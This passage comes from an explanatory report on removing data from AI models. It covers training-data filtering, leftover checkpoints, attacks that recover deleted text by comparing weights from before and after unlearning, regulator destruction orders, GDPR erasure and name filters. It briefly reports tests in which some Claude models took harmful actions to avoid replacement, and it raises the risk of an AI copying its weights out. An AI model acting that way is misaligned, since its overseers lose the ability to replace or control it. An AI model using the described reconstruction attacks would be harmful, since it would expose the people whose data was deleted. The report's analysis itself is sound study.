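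Biology may be different, because many of its facts come from experiments and can't be deduced from general principles. Filtering should therefore work best for arbitrary details and worst for knowledge that a model can derive. Nobody has established how much of the knowledge needed for a weapon can be derived, and a model that can search the web or direct laboratory work would not have to derive everything.

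### What developers say about hazardous knowledge

In their joint statement on cryptography, the companies write that they have restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and withheld their methods. They are also adding safeguards, both to the models they sell and to those they keep in-house, that are meant to stop the models from helping anyone break common encryption methods in new ways. The companies don't claim that the models lack any knowledge or ability, and the models could still be fully able to find such attacks. Outsiders can't check from the statement how well the safeguards work.

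O'Brien and colleagues collected statements from 2025 in which developers were similarly cautious about biology. Anthropic applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 because it "could not rule out" that the model could significantly help people with basic scientific training to make or obtain a weapon. OpenAI treated its ChatGPT Agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry as a precaution. Google warned that revisions of Gemini 2.5 Pro in the following months might reach the company's threshold for harmful help to novices. The developers justified safeguards by what their models might be able to do, and did not suggest that the models lacked the hazardous knowledge.

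Statements about filtering are harder to assess. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers had mentioned filtering harmful content out of their pretraining data. None gave precise details of what or how much they had filtered, how they had done it, or how they had tested the result. A year later, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reported that model cards, the documents developers publish with a model, still often omit the amount of data filtered.

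The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) shows how little a developer's statement about filtering can contain. Its section on filtering lists the removal of duplicates, sexual content and several kinds of personal data, but gives no quantities or error rates. Filters aimed at "individual harms" are planned for future models. A reader who saw only the section's introductory phrase, "pretraining data filtering for harmful content", might assume that the filters covered hazardous biology, but nothing in the description supports that assumption.

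Developers of biological models have been more specific. The training data of Evo 2, a genome model, exclude viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants. Someone with the data could check this. The model may still be able to learn about such viruses after training. Maiwald and colleagues cite an experiment in which fine-tuning Evo 2 on the excluded genomes improved some of the abilities of concern.

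"We filtered hazardous biology from the training data" is therefore a weaker claim than "This model does not know hazardous biology", which in turn is weaker than "Nobody can use this model for hazardous biology". O'Brien and colleagues' evidence supports a version of the first and, for the topics they tested, part of the second. Their experiment with the abstracts refutes the third for their own models. A developer that released the strongly filtered version could honestly write:

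We removed every document that contained two or more terms from our list, about 8% of the web documents. The model then did no better than chance when it had to rate answers to hazardous biology questions one at a time. It can still use hazardous text in a prompt, and someone with suitable papers could teach it the missing biology for under $100 of computing.

### Why an open release can't be corrected

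If the developer of a closed-weight model discovers that its filter missed a collection of virology papers, the developer can add a safeguard the same day and later replace the weights on its own computers. Every user then gets the new version, whether they want it or not.

The developer of an open-weight model can correct it only by publishing a new version. Downloaded copies of the old version run without any connection to the developer, who usually doesn't know who has them. Users who want the correction can switch, but someone who wants the virology knowledge will keep the old weights or get them from another person who kept them. Honest users and websites may comply with a new licence or a takedown request, but copies on private disks will still contain that knowledge.

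The developer therefore has to find the mistakes before release. Its safeguards also have to withstand methods that don't exist yet, because an attacker can wait for a better training technique, cheaper chips or a newly published dataset and use it on the same weights. A test such as 10,000 steps of fine-tuning shows only what one attack achieved at one time, and O'Brien and colleagues warn that better attacks would probably extract more from their models.

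An outdated model may matter less if newer ones can do more, but that depends on what other developers release, so its own developer can't promise it. In a release note, the developer can truthfully state which attacks the weights withstood and on what date, but can't promise to fix whatever someone later finds in copies already downloaded.

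## Old checkpoints, backups and models built from a model

Even a developer that never releases its weights has more than one model to deal with after a deletion request. A training run produces many saved files, and people use the finished model to build others. Replacing the model in use doesn't change any of these files or models.

### What a training run leaves behind

Training software saves a checkpoint at regular intervals. To resume training from one, the developer needs the weights and the *optimiser state*, the running averages that the training algorithm uses to set each step. Adam, a common algorithm, keeps two averages for every weight, one of recent gradients and one of their squares. For a model the size of the larger Apertus, adding these averages and a more precise copy of the weights, at four bytes per number, increases the size of a checkpoint from 140 gigabytes to about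 a terabyte.

The optimiser state can also hold a trace of a document, because it includes a running average of gradients. A file saved just after the model trained on the patient's page contains a diluted copy of the gradient from that page. If the average keeps 90% of its old value at each step, that gradient's share shrinks to less than a thirty-thousandth of its original size after 100 steps. *TRACE* (2026), a paper on recovering deleted text, lists several methods for reconstructing training text from gradients, though averages over large batches would be much harder to use.

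Backup systems copy these files to other disks. The developer fine-tunes the base model into assistants and distils smaller models from those assistants. It also uses these models to generate *synthetic data* (text for training other models). Some customers fine-tune their own versions on the developer's computers, and copies of an open-weight model also exist on other people's computers.

### Following one deletion

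Suppose the developer saved 100 evenly spaced checkpoints of model A, which trained once on the clinic's page and its eleven near-copies, scattered at random. On average, the first of the twelve comes up a thirteenth of the way through training, so about 92 of the checkpoints come from after that point. The developer now deletes all twelve pages from its training files and trains model B without them. That leaves everything else it made from A or from the old files:

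| What still exists | Connection to the page | What the developer can do |
|---|---|---|
| About 8 early checkpoints | None | Keep them |
| About 92 later checkpoints, with optimiser states | Trained on it | Delete them |
| Backups of the training files and weights | Copies | Delete them, or wait for newer backups to overwrite them |
| Assistant fine-tuned from A | Started from A's weights | Delete it and fine-tune B |
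| Small model distilled from the assistant | Learned from its replies | Delete it and distil the new assistant |
| Synthetic text written by A | A trained on the page | Search it for the record, or have B write new text |
| Model C, trained on the synthetic text | Indirect | Train it again on new text |
| Customers' versions on the developer's computers | Started from A's weights | Withdraw them, so that customers have to fine-tune again |
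| Downloaded weights | Copies of A | Ask people to delete them |

The developer can't enforce the last row. It may also decide to stop earlier, at model C, which started from random weights and never trained on the patient's page. If a search of the synthetic text finds neither her name nor her diagnosis, C has probably learned little about her. Lee and colleagues' distillation experiments support this, since students trained from random weights learned little of what their teachers no longer showed. But her page may still have influenced C, because A might have written slightly different text if it had never trained on that page. It is therefore safer to tell her "We trained C on text written by a model that had trained on your page, and we found nothing about you in that text" than "Your page did not influence C".

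Users also post A's replies on websites from which other companies collect training data, and nobody has a list of the models trained on those replies.

### Why developers keep old weights

The most immediate reason to keep checkpoints is to recover from failures. If the computers fail on the last day of a five-day run on 128 chips, a developer without checkpoints has to start again, while one that saves every hour loses at most 128 chip-hours. Developers also return to an earlier checkpoint when training goes wrong. According to *TRACE*, they keep versions from before and after an update so that they can reverse it, find faults or let someone audit it. Researchers need old checkpoints to repeat experiments and study how abilities develop. Some deletion methods, including sharded training and replay, also depend on old checkpoints. A court case can oblige a developer to keep a model as evidence.

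The clearest published promise is in Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025). The company promises to keep the weights of every model it has publicly released, and of any model it puts to significant internal use after making the commitment, for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic wants to be able to make past models available again, both for users who value them and for research. It is also responding to tests in which some Claude models took harmful actions to avoid replacement, and to the possibility that models might have interests of their own that matter morally. Storing weights costs little, but the cost of keeping models available to the public grows roughly in proportion to their number.

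In its constitution for Claude, which describes the character it wants its models to have, Anthropic commits to preserving model weights except in extreme cases, such as a legal duty to delete them. It also says it will try to preserve them if the company ceases to exist. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026 but kept it available to paying users, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. It did not promise to do the same for other models.

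OpenAI's public statements are less definite. When the company retired GPT-4 in 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that it would keep the weights on "a special hard drive" for future historians (quoted in TechRadar's *Goodbye, ChatGPT-4*). He was writing about one model and didn't state a general retention policy. OpenAI (2026) later announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT but keep it available to software developers for the time being. It had already withdrawn GPT-4o once and brought it back after users complained, so it can't have destroyed the weights the first time. A developer that says it has retired a model has therefore not necessarily deleted it.

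The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that the company's steps went beyond anything he had seen at other AI labs. However, Anthropic's promise covers finished models, not the files saved during training. Anthropic hasn't disclosed how long it keeps intermediate checkpoints, optimiser states and backups, and other large developers of closed-weight models appear not to have either. A user who asks one of these developers to delete something therefore can't tell how many affected copies will remain.

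Keeping weights is also risky when they contain dangerous knowledge. In *On model weight preservation*, Olle Häggström imagines that Anthropic has to shut down a model with dangerous abilities, for example in building biological weapons. He argues that keeping the weights could then be unacceptably reckless, because an outsider might steal them or an AI might copy them out, and that Anthropic should break its promise to keep them. A milder version of the problem arises whenever a developer uses unlearning to remove hazardous virology knowledge from a model. The earlier checkpoint still has all of that knowledge, so a thief would prefer it to the model in use.

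### Comparing a model before and after deletion

An old checkpoint can also make a correctly retrained model less private. *Breaking the Gold Standard* (Wu, Pang and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who has two versions of a model, one trained on the removed text and one retrained without it. The difference between their predictions shows what the removed text made more likely.

The attacker combines the two versions' probabilities for each possible next token:

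log q = log p<sub>new</sub> + w (log p<sub>old</sub> − log p<sub>new</sub>)

Here q is a score, and w sets how much to exaggerate the difference between the two versions. Suppose the old model gives "diabetes" a probability of 40% and "epilepsy" 30% as the patient's diagnosis, while the retrained model gives them 45% and 10%. Both versions rank diabetes first. With w = 2, the score is the old probability squared, divided by the new one. Diabetes scores 0.36 and epilepsy 0.90, so the attacker picks epilepsy, which is the correct diagnosis. Wu and colleagues also exclude tokens to which the old model gives an extremely low probability, because exaggerating small differences can otherwise produce nonsense.

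They tested this on two models they had fine-tuned on news, questions about TOFU's invented authors, or biology papers. To make the retrained version, they went back to the pretrained model and repeated the fine-tuning without a tenth of the data. The attacker knew the first half of each removed sentence, or the question for TOFU, and had to produce the rest exactly. The table shows how often each approach succeeded.

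| Removed text | Model | Retrained version alone | Old version alone | Both compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | Phi-1.5 | 0.4% | 10.1% | 22.4% |
| News | Llama 2, 7B | 1.3% | 38.4% | 43.8% |
| Invented authors | Phi-1.5 | 0.5% | 7.0% | 12.0% |
| Invented authors | Llama 2, 7B | 1.0% | 9.3% | 13.3% |
| Biology papers | Phi-1.5 | 0.9% | 6.9% | 19.2% |
| Biology papers | Llama 2, 7B | 0.6% | 5.0% | 7.5% |

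They also made up 1,000 patient records and simulated an attacker who knew details such as a patient's name and date of birth. The attacker recovered 14% of the removed records from the old version alone and 21% by comparing it with the retrained version, but none from the retrained version alone.

Wu and colleagues conclude that unlearning can increase the risk of a leak. This is true if the attacker already has the old model or saved its token probabilities during an earlier attack. For anyone else, retraining removed nearly all the risk in these tests. With Llama 2 and the news texts, most of the risk came from the old model itself, and comparing it with the retrained one added only about five percentage points.

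The comparison works best when little else has changed between the two versions. Wu and colleagues tried to disguise the deletion by adding up to ten times as much unrelated text to the retraining data, but this lowered the comparison's success rate only slightly. Adding noise to the training steps hid the deletion better but ruined the model. Both versions in these tests had the same pretraining. A new base model with different random starting weights, a different size and months of new data would differ from its predecessor in many other ways. Those differences would probably hide one missing page much better, but the experiments didn't test this.

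### Reconstruction without any of the deleted text

*TRACE*, from October 2026, removes the need to know part of the text. The attacker has only the model's weights from before and after unlearning. The attack mainly targets models unlearned by methods that fine-tune the old weights, such as gradient ascent and NPO.

TRACE first compares the two versions' *embeddings*, the lists of numbers that represent each token at the model's input. In many models, fine-tuning on a text changes the embeddings of only the tokens that occur in it, so the comparison yields a short list of the tokens involved in the unlearning. TRACE builds sentences from this list one token at a time, keeping the candidates that the old version predicts well but the new version predicts much worse. To avoid reconstructing the same sentence repeatedly, it collects many different openings before completing them.

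With Llama 2 (7 billion weights), TRACE recovered 90–96% of the removed texts exactly, across six unlearning methods and two datasets, TOFU and news. The researchers removed eight texts at a time in these tests. When they removed 128, TRACE recovered 71–74%. A similar search that used only the old version recovered 8–38% in the eight-text tests, so most of the success came from comparing the two versions. Rounding the unlearned model's weights to 4 bits hardly affected the attack.

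Retraining protected the removed text much better than NPO did. In a smaller model, TRACE recovered 51% of the removed news texts after NPO but only 5% after retraining from the same starting point. It recovered 28% after NPO when the attacker had both versions' token probabilities but not their weights.

These rates probably overstate the danger to a page that a model saw once in pretraining. The models had trained on the texts for four or more passes, and recovery rose with the number of passes. Most of the news texts were single sentences, and in one published example the attack failed completely on a long article. TRACE is also designed to produce about twelve reconstructions for every eight removed texts, and the success rate doesn't account for the wrong ones, so an attacker would still have to work out which sentences were real.

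The attack makes a common way of correcting mistakes in open-weight models risky. If the developer unlearns the patient's page and publishes the new weights, anyone who kept the old weights can compare the two to learn where to look for what was removed. If the developer instead waits for the next base model, users won't have even a partial correction until then.

### Orders to destroy models

Regulators have sometimes required companies to destroy models as well as data. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, ordered this in 2019 in its case against Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had harvested Facebook users' data. Digiday's *Why the FTC is forcing tech firms to kill their algorithms* traces the practice to that order. In 2021 the Supreme Court limited the FTC's power to make companies repay money. Privacy + Security Academy's *FTC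 Privacy Enforcement in 2026 and Beyond* (2026) reports that the agency then signalled it would rely more on other remedies, including the destruction of models.

The best-known case concerns Everalbum, whose app, Ever, stored people's photos. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* gave Everalbum 30 days to delete the photos and videos of users who had asked to deactivate their accounts. It gave the company 90 days to delete the numerical descriptions of users' faces that it had made without their express consent, and to destroy any models or algorithms "developed in whole or in part" with biometric information from the app's users.

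For each step, the company had to give the FTC a written statement sworn under penalty of perjury. The order also let the agency demand records and interview staff, but it didn't require any technical test of the company's remaining models.

The words "in whole or in part" seem to cover a model fine-tuned from one trained on the photos. It is less clear whether they cover a distilled model that learned only from another model's outputs. The Washington Legal Foundation (2021) wrote that the order left questions open, including whether it covered derived models and whether the company lost its intellectual property rights or only the use of them.

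A year later, the FTC used almost the same wording against WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo. The companies collected health information from children as young as eight without proper parental consent. They paid a $1.5 million penalty, according to the Department of Justice's *Weight Management Companies Kurbo Inc. and WW International Inc*, and had to destroy any algorithms derived from the data. But Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022) points out that nobody had alleged that Kurbo trained algorithms on the data, so there may have been none to destroy.

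In 2023 the FTC extended such an order to other companies' copies. It required the pharmacy chain Rite Aid to delete images from its facial recognition system and the algorithms made from them, and to tell third parties to do the same. In January 2025 South Korea's privacy regulator ordered the payment company Alipay to destroy a credit-scoring model built with Kakao Pay users' data. In 2022 the Italian and French regulators ordered the face-search company Clearview AI to delete its stored data on people in their countries.

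A 2026 case shows how little evidence of deletion the public may get. In 2014, the dating site OkCupid gave about 3 million user photos to Clarifai, a facial recognition company, without the users' knowledge. The FTC settled with OkCupid and its owner in March 2026 without a fine and did not accuse Clarifai of wrongdoing, according to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos*. PetaPixel's *AI Facial Recognition Firm Deletes Millions of OkCupid User Photos* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that Clarifai certified to the FTC on 7 April that it had deleted the photos. On 16 April, the company told the office of Representative Lori Trahan that it had deleted any models trained on them and had not shared the photos.

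Clarifai had twelve years to build further models from the first ones. Its reported assurance covers models "trained on the data", which may or may not include models distilled from those models. Neither assurance gives outsiders a way to check it, and an inspection of Clarifai's computers could not rule out a copy elsewhere.

No test of a finished model can prove that every other copy is gone, but a sworn statement is still worth having because a named person who swears falsely risks prosecution. The statement would be more useful if it listed the checkpoints, the backups and the models built from them, because an investigator could then check the list against storage records for omissions.

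### Keeping evidence while deleting data

Deleting old weights can destroy the proof of what a company did. If the patient sues the developer, she may need model A's old weights to show that the model reproduced her diagnosis, and an author may need them to show that it reproduced a book. An auditor also needs checkpoints to check a training log or replay training exactly, and some of those checkpoints will have been trained on the disputed page. But every extra copy can leak, and the attacks in *Breaking the Gold Standard* and *TRACE* require both the old version and the new one. *TRACE* notes that engineers and auditors may have legitimate access to both.

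The Everalbum order contains a workable compromise. The company could keep material that a court, a government agency or the law required it to keep, including evidence for pending litigation. But it had to tell the FTC in detail what it was keeping and which obligation prevented it from deleting the material. Once that obligation ended, the company had 30 days to delete the material and swear that it had done so.

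A legal hold of this kind has a stated reason and eventually ends. Preserving weights for research, for historians or for a model's possible welfare has no set end, so a developer that does this can't make the patient the same promise. Anthropic's exception for a legal duty to delete weights would cover an order like the one against Everalbum, but it's unclear whether it would cover an informal request from someone whose page was one of billions in the training data.

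A developer can reduce the conflict by keeping less. To show what model A could recite, a court needs the released weights, not all 92 affected checkpoints and their optimiser states. The developer can encrypt one copy, give the key to someone outside the engineering team and record every use. It can also publish a digital fingerprint of the file, so that a court can later confirm that nobody has altered it. The letter to the patient could then read:

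We deleted your page from our training files and stopped using the model trained on it. We have deleted all of that model's checkpoints and backups except one encrypted copy of its weights, which a court has ordered us to preserve. We will delete that copy within 30 days of the order ending and confirm the deletion to you in a sworn statement.

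## Personal data: deletion rights and what companies tell users

If the patient lives in the European Union, she can ask the developer to delete her page without having to sue. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives her a right to erasure of her personal data, and the developer has to answer her request. The right can clearly cover the copy of her page in the training files, but regulators disagree about whether it also covers the model's weights.

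### What Article 17 requires

Article 17 of the GDPR applies to *controllers*, the organisations that decide why and how to use personal data. A controller must erase a person's data without undue delay if any of six grounds applies. Four matter most here:

- The controller no longer needs the data for its original purpose.
- The person withdraws her consent, and the controller has no other legal basis.
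- She objects, and the controller has no overriding reason to continue.
- The controller used the data unlawfully.

The controller normally has a month to reply to an erasure request. It can refuse, for example, if it needs the data for a legal claim or to meet a legal duty, or if erasure would interfere with freedom of expression.

Developers that copy pages from the web seldom have anyone's consent. They usually rely on "legitimate interest", a legal basis that requires them to weigh their own interest against the rights of the people concerned. Those people can then object on grounds relating to their own situation. The patient has a further argument because the GDPR protects health data, including her epilepsy, more strictly. One exception covers data that a person has clearly made public herself, but here the clinic published the page by mistake.

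The GDPR doesn't mention model weights, but it applies to personal data, which it defines as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. If a model's weights contain such information about a patient who asks the developer to delete her data, her request may cover the weights. If they don't, the developer can meet its duty by deleting files and dealing with what its chatbot tells people about her.

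### Hamburg's argument that models store no personal data

The Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection's *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (July 2024) argues that a language model's weights contain no personal data. It uses the sentence "Mia Müller hat gelogen" ("Mia Müller has lied") as an example. A language model splits the name into tokens such as "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". None of these identifies anyone, and the model uses the same tokens in other words. According to the paper, training leaves only general patterns, such as how often "ller" follows "Mü".

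The paper then considers the case law of the EU's Court of Justice, which had not yet ruled on language models. The court's earlier cases concerned identifiers such as IP addresses and vehicle identification numbers, which, unlike tokens, point to a particular person or to something that person owns. Researchers have made models recite personal data, but the court counts only means of identification that are lawful and take proportionate effort. The Hamburg authority doubts that extraction attacks qualify, because they require expertise and a copy of the training data to check the results against, and they may break German law.

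On this view, nobody can direct an erasure request at a model. The patient could still ask the developer to correct or erase its chatbot's inputs and outputs. A company could also lawfully use a model that someone else had trained unlawfully. The Danish authority had already taken a similar position, comparing a model to a statistical report.

A text file can contain the name "Mia Müller" even though it stores the name as character codes that individually identify no one. The argument about tokens fails for the same reason. A model's ability to output her name together with the claim about her is what matters. Models can recite whole passages, so at least some links between names and claims survive training.

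The argument about effort is better, but it depends on facts that differ between models and change over time. The Hamburg authority dismisses one $200 attack because the money covered 25 million queries but not the researchers' time or the work of comparing the results with nine terabytes of text. But the developer already has the training data, and the patient can recognise her own ten-digit number without it. The authority is right, though, that a plausible reply about someone doesn't prove memorisation, since the model may have guessed.

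### The European test for an anonymous model

Five months later, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national authorities, took a different view in reply to questions from Ireland. Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) accepts that weights don't look like records of people, but states that information can relate to a person even when its encoding hides the connection, and that personal data from training may remain "absorbed" in the weights.

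According to the EDPB, models built to reproduce personal data, such as one fine-tuned to imitate a particular person's voice, always contain personal data. Authorities have to decide case by case whether any other model trained on personal data is anonymous. They may call it anonymous only if, for every person in the training data, it is very unlikely that someone will extract that person's data directly from the model or obtain it by asking questions, whether on purpose or by accident. The EDPB says the likelihood must be "insignificant" but doesn't give a number.

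Authorities must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to extract personal data, including people who were never supposed to have the model. They judge what is likely by the cost, the time needed and the available technology. The test therefore resembles the promise "Nobody can get it out of this model", except that it excludes attacks no one would realistically try. The whole model fails if one patient's number is easy to extract, even if the other people in the training data are safe.

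The EDPB also cautions that successful tests against well-known attacks show resistance only to those attacks. Measures that control a model's outputs may do nothing against someone with direct access to the weights. A model that anyone can download may need tougher tests than one that only a company's employees can use. A developer that has only fine-tuned an open-weight model to withhold personal data would find it hard to pass such tests. Deeb and Roger made models unlearn a set of facts, then recovered most of them by retraining the models on unrelated facts. Differential privacy is stronger evidence, and the EDPB gives it particular weight, but its guarantee weakens when the training data contains many copies of a page.

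The developer has to document all this. If an authority can't confirm from the documents that the developer took effective measures, it can find a breach of the GDPR's accountability rule even if nobody has extracted anything from the model. Telling users "Our model is anonymous" is therefore much riskier for a developer than telling them "We deleted your page from our training files."

If the authority decides that model A is not anonymous, the opinion doesn't explain how to erase one person's data from the weights. It does list measures that can help a developer justify its use of personal data. One is to let people report that a model reproduces their data, so that the developer can try unlearning. Another is to use techniques after training that "attempt to remove or suppress personal data". The EDPB presents these measures as going beyond what the law requires, so listing them doesn't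 settle whether suppression would satisfy Article 17.

An EDPB opinion guides the national authorities but is not a court judgment. Given the evidence about memorisation, the opinion's case-by-case approach is more convincing than Hamburg's general rule. But it leaves developers and patients less certain, since two authorities could examine the same model and disagree about what is insignificant.

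### Models trained on unlawfully used data

The two authorities also differ over what follows when a developer had no right to use the data. According to the EDPB, a data protection authority can fine the developer, restrict the use of the data or order the developer to erase the part of the dataset it used unlawfully. If erasing that part is impossible, the authority can order the developer to destroy the whole dataset or the model, provided this is proportionate. It may consider that the developer could retrain the model instead.

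If a model was unlawfully trained on personal data and still contains that data, later use of the model can be unlawful too, whether by the developer or by another company. A company using another developer's model should check where the training data came from and whether an authority or court has found a breach. It can't rely entirely on the developer's declaration that the system complies with data protection law.

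If the developer can show that the finished model is anonymous, the GDPR no longer applies to running it, and the unlawful training doesn't affect later use. Hamburg's view gives every language model this protection. The EDPB requires developers to provide evidence of anonymity first, which gives them a strong incentive to overstate that evidence.

### California's "capable of outputting"

California's legislature amended the state's main privacy law, the California Consumer Privacy Act, through *AB-1008 California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018* (2024). The bill lists formats in which personal information can exist, including paper and video files and "artificial intelligence systems that are capable of outputting personal information". The amendment took effect on 1 January 2025, according to EPIC's *California Legislative Session Roundup*.

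The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1008 (Bauer-Kahan)* describes an earlier draft of the bill that explicitly covered "the model weights of artificial neural networks". That draft also excluded information gathered by mass scraping of websites from the "publicly available" category, which the privacy law doesn't cover. Both provisions were removed before the final vote. The California Chamber of Commerce (2024) still asked the governor to veto the bill, which it considered inaccurate about the formats in which personal information exists.

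Staff at California's privacy agency had supported AB 1008 as a restatement of existing law. Mahoney wrote in *Legislative Update and Possible Authorization for CPPA's Positions on Pending Legislation* (2024) that businesses must respond to requests to access, correct or delete personal information in AI systems. Before the governor signed the bill, the Future of Privacy Forum's *FPF Letter on AB 1008* (2024) pointed out that a system is more than a model, a distinction on which the bill's effects depend.

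Suppose model A can recite the patient's diagnosis, but a filter in the chatbot reliably blocks it. One could argue that the system is no longer capable of outputting the diagnosis, even though the weights haven't changed. The legal commentary *California Enacts "genAI" Laws That Introduce New Privacy and Transparency Requirements* (2024) recommends exploring output filters and suppression as ways to meet the law's obligations, and says it's unclear whether the law covers the model itself. A company that relies on this reading should tell the user about the filter and not call it deletion.

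### What the Digital Omnibus would change

The EU may soon add a similar fallback to the GDPR. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. As quoted by Out-Law News, the Commission wanted developers who identify health data or other sensitive data in an AI model to remove it. If removal would take disproportionate effort, notably because it would mean re-engineering the model, the developer should instead prevent the data from influencing outputs or reaching third parties.

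The member states agreed on their own position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the position allows sensitive data in training only as leftovers that nobody collected deliberately. A developer that finds such data must delete it or, if that is technically impossible, keep it out of outputs and away from third parties.

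How often this exception excuses developers will depend on the wording of the final law. A strict test of impossibility would rarely excuse them, because retraining is nearly always technically possible. A test of disproportionate effort would almost always excuse them if the alternative is to retrain a large model for one page. An earlier draft, described in Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR*, allowed either excuse. The fallback works better for closed models than for open ones. A developer that publishes weights from which someone can extract the patient's diagnosis has arguably made the diagnosis available to third parties, even if its own chatbot filters it out.

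The member states' position would also state explicitly that developers may rely on legitimate interest to train on personal data. They had rejected such a rule in an April compromise, reported in Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. noyb's *AI* (2026) calls the new position "digital expropriation". People would keep the right to object, but ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* argues that this right becomes "largely theoretical" once their data are in a trained model.

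None of this is law yet. In *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), Rudl expects the European Parliament to settle its position in February, after which the two sides have to negotiate. The member states also want the EDPB to explain what anonymisation requires in practice.

### What companies have told their users

Companies' opt-out notices mostly cover future training. LinkedIn told users on its help page in September 2024 that opting out would keep their data out of later training but would not affect training already done. Meta similarly stated in 2024, on its form for Europeans who objected to training on their public posts, that an accepted objection would apply from then on. OpenAI promised on its help page in 2025 that it would not train on new conversations once a user had opted out.

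When Anthropic changed its consumer terms in August 2025, it said that if a user switches training off, the company will stop using their new chats and stored earlier chats for future training. The earlier chats remain part of training runs already underway and models already trained.

In 2025, Google warned in its notice for the Gemini app that deleting a chat from one's account would not delete copies that human reviewers had seen. Google separated those copies from the account and kept them for up to three years.

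These pages change often, so anyone relying on one should save a dated copy. Sorted by the four promises, the wording from 2024 and 2025 looks like this:

| Promise | What the companies offered |
|---|---|
| "We deleted your data from our datasets" | Google: deletion from the account, except for reviewed copies |
| "This model was not influenced by it" | Anthropic, LinkedIn, Meta and OpenAI: no use in later training |
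| "This model will not output it" | OpenAI: people in some places could ask it to keep their data out of ChatGPT's replies |
| "Nobody can get it out of this model" | No company |

The notices from LinkedIn and Anthropic are honest about the models the companies had already trained. The promise about future training is weaker than it may sound, because a company could keep that promise and still start its next model from an old checkpoint or train it on text the old model generated. To rule out any influence from the earlier chats, the notice would have to exclude both practices.

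An opt-out also covers only what a user supplies through her own account. It doesn't cover the clinic's page, or what a neighbour who hasn't opted out tells a chatbot about her health. For that data she needs the right to object or the right to erasure, and to use either she has to know that the company holds the data.

### The Irish commitments on private messages

A person who emails a friend usually can't know whether the friend has let an AI agent read the inbox. *DPC statement on AI agents* (4 December 2026), from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, addresses this situation. The commission supervises many large technology companies for the whole EU. Several of them had planned to train models on data that their agents extracted from private messages. After talks with the commission, they gave clear commitments that this "will not now happen".

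The commission considers such training a serious intrusion that breaks the GDPR. Several companies also made commitments about health data and other sensitive data, but those talks are continuing. The statement doesn't name the companies, reproduce the commitments or describe how anyone will check them. The commission promises to work to ensure the companies keep their commitments and to take further action if necessary.

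These commitments are much easier to keep than a promise to remove the messages later. The company only has to keep one source of data out of its training files. If some messages slip in, it can delete them like any other file, as long as it finds them before a model has trained on them. The commitments also protect people who will never complain because they don't know an agent has read their messages.

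They are also easier to check. An inspector can follow the data from the agent's logs to the training files and see who has permission to move them. The inspector could also send a test account an email containing a long random string, have an agent read it, and search the training files for the string weeks later. Finding it would prove the company had broken its promise. If the search found nothing, that would be good evidence about that one route, but the inspector would still have to check for others. No comparably simple search can find an email's influence on finished weights.

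An agent may summarise an email in its reply to the user, and the company may train on such replies. A commitment that covered only the original messages would still allow training on the summaries. The commission's description is broader, since it refers to data extracted from message services "through interactions with an agent", but whether summaries count depends on the wording of the unpublished commitments.

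Ireland's Data Protection Commission usually intervenes early. Its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes voluntary talks with companies to get products changed before any processing of personal data begins. The EDPB similarly recommends a reasonable delay between collecting a dataset and training on it, so that people can object while deletion still works.

### Filters on names

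The quickest remedy for a model that has already trained on someone's data is a filter, software that checks each reply against a list of names and blocks it if one appears. The developer can add a name within minutes without risking damage to the model, and can remove it if adding it was a mistake. Both the EDPB and the Hamburg authority list filters among the measures a company can take.

In late 2024, ChatGPT users noticed a filter that blocked certain names. The chatbot stopped with an error whenever it was about to write "David Mayer", which OpenAI explained was a name one of its tools had flagged by mistake. Other blocked names included Brian Hood, an Australian mayor whom ChatGPT had falsely described as a convicted criminal. A filter helps someone in Hood's position a lot because it immediately stops the falsehood from reaching ordinary users.

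But if 200 people share the patient's name, a filter on that name also hides the other 199, including any who want to be found. A filter can't correct an error either. In 2024 a public figure complained to Austria's data protection authority that ChatGPT gave a wrong date of birth for him. According to the complaint, OpenAI replied that it couldn't correct the date, and that blocking it would mean blocking everything else about him.

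Filters are also easy to get around, sometimes by accident. If the neighbour types the patient's name and asks what illness she has, the chatbot may reply with just "epilepsy". A filter that checks only replies for her name would miss this. One that also checks questions would catch it, but would miss a misspelling, her maiden name, or a description of her as the woman who runs the bakery in her town. Shah and colleagues' indirect questions worked in much the same way on models that had unlearned a fact.

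A list of names that a chatbot won't discuss creates its own privacy problem. If the chatbot refuses to discuss one private person but answers questions about her sister, a neighbour can guess that she asked to be on the list. A rule against answering health questions about any private individual would protect her better, because it doesn't single her out and also covers people who never made a request.

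Whatever rule a filter uses, it leaves the model's weights unchanged, so anyone who runs the model without the filter may still get the patient's diagnosis. A developer that has added a filter can truthfully tell her, "Our chatbot now blocks replies that mention your name," but it would be false to say that it has erased her data from the model.

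## The claim that models store no copies of their training text

Developers have also made the much broader claim that their models store no copies of any of their training text. In 2023 OpenAI told the US Copyright Office that its models "do not store copies of the information that they learn from" and consist of large strings of numbers. Google stated that "there is no copy of the training data" in the model itself, whether text, images or other formats. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) quotes both statements and reports experiments that contradict them.

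Whether a model stores copies of its training text matters because copyright law gives authors control over copies of their books. If a model's weights contain a copy of a book, anyone who copies the weights also copies the book. A developer that trained its model in a country with permissive laws could then infringe copyright wherever it distributes the model.

### The case for the claim

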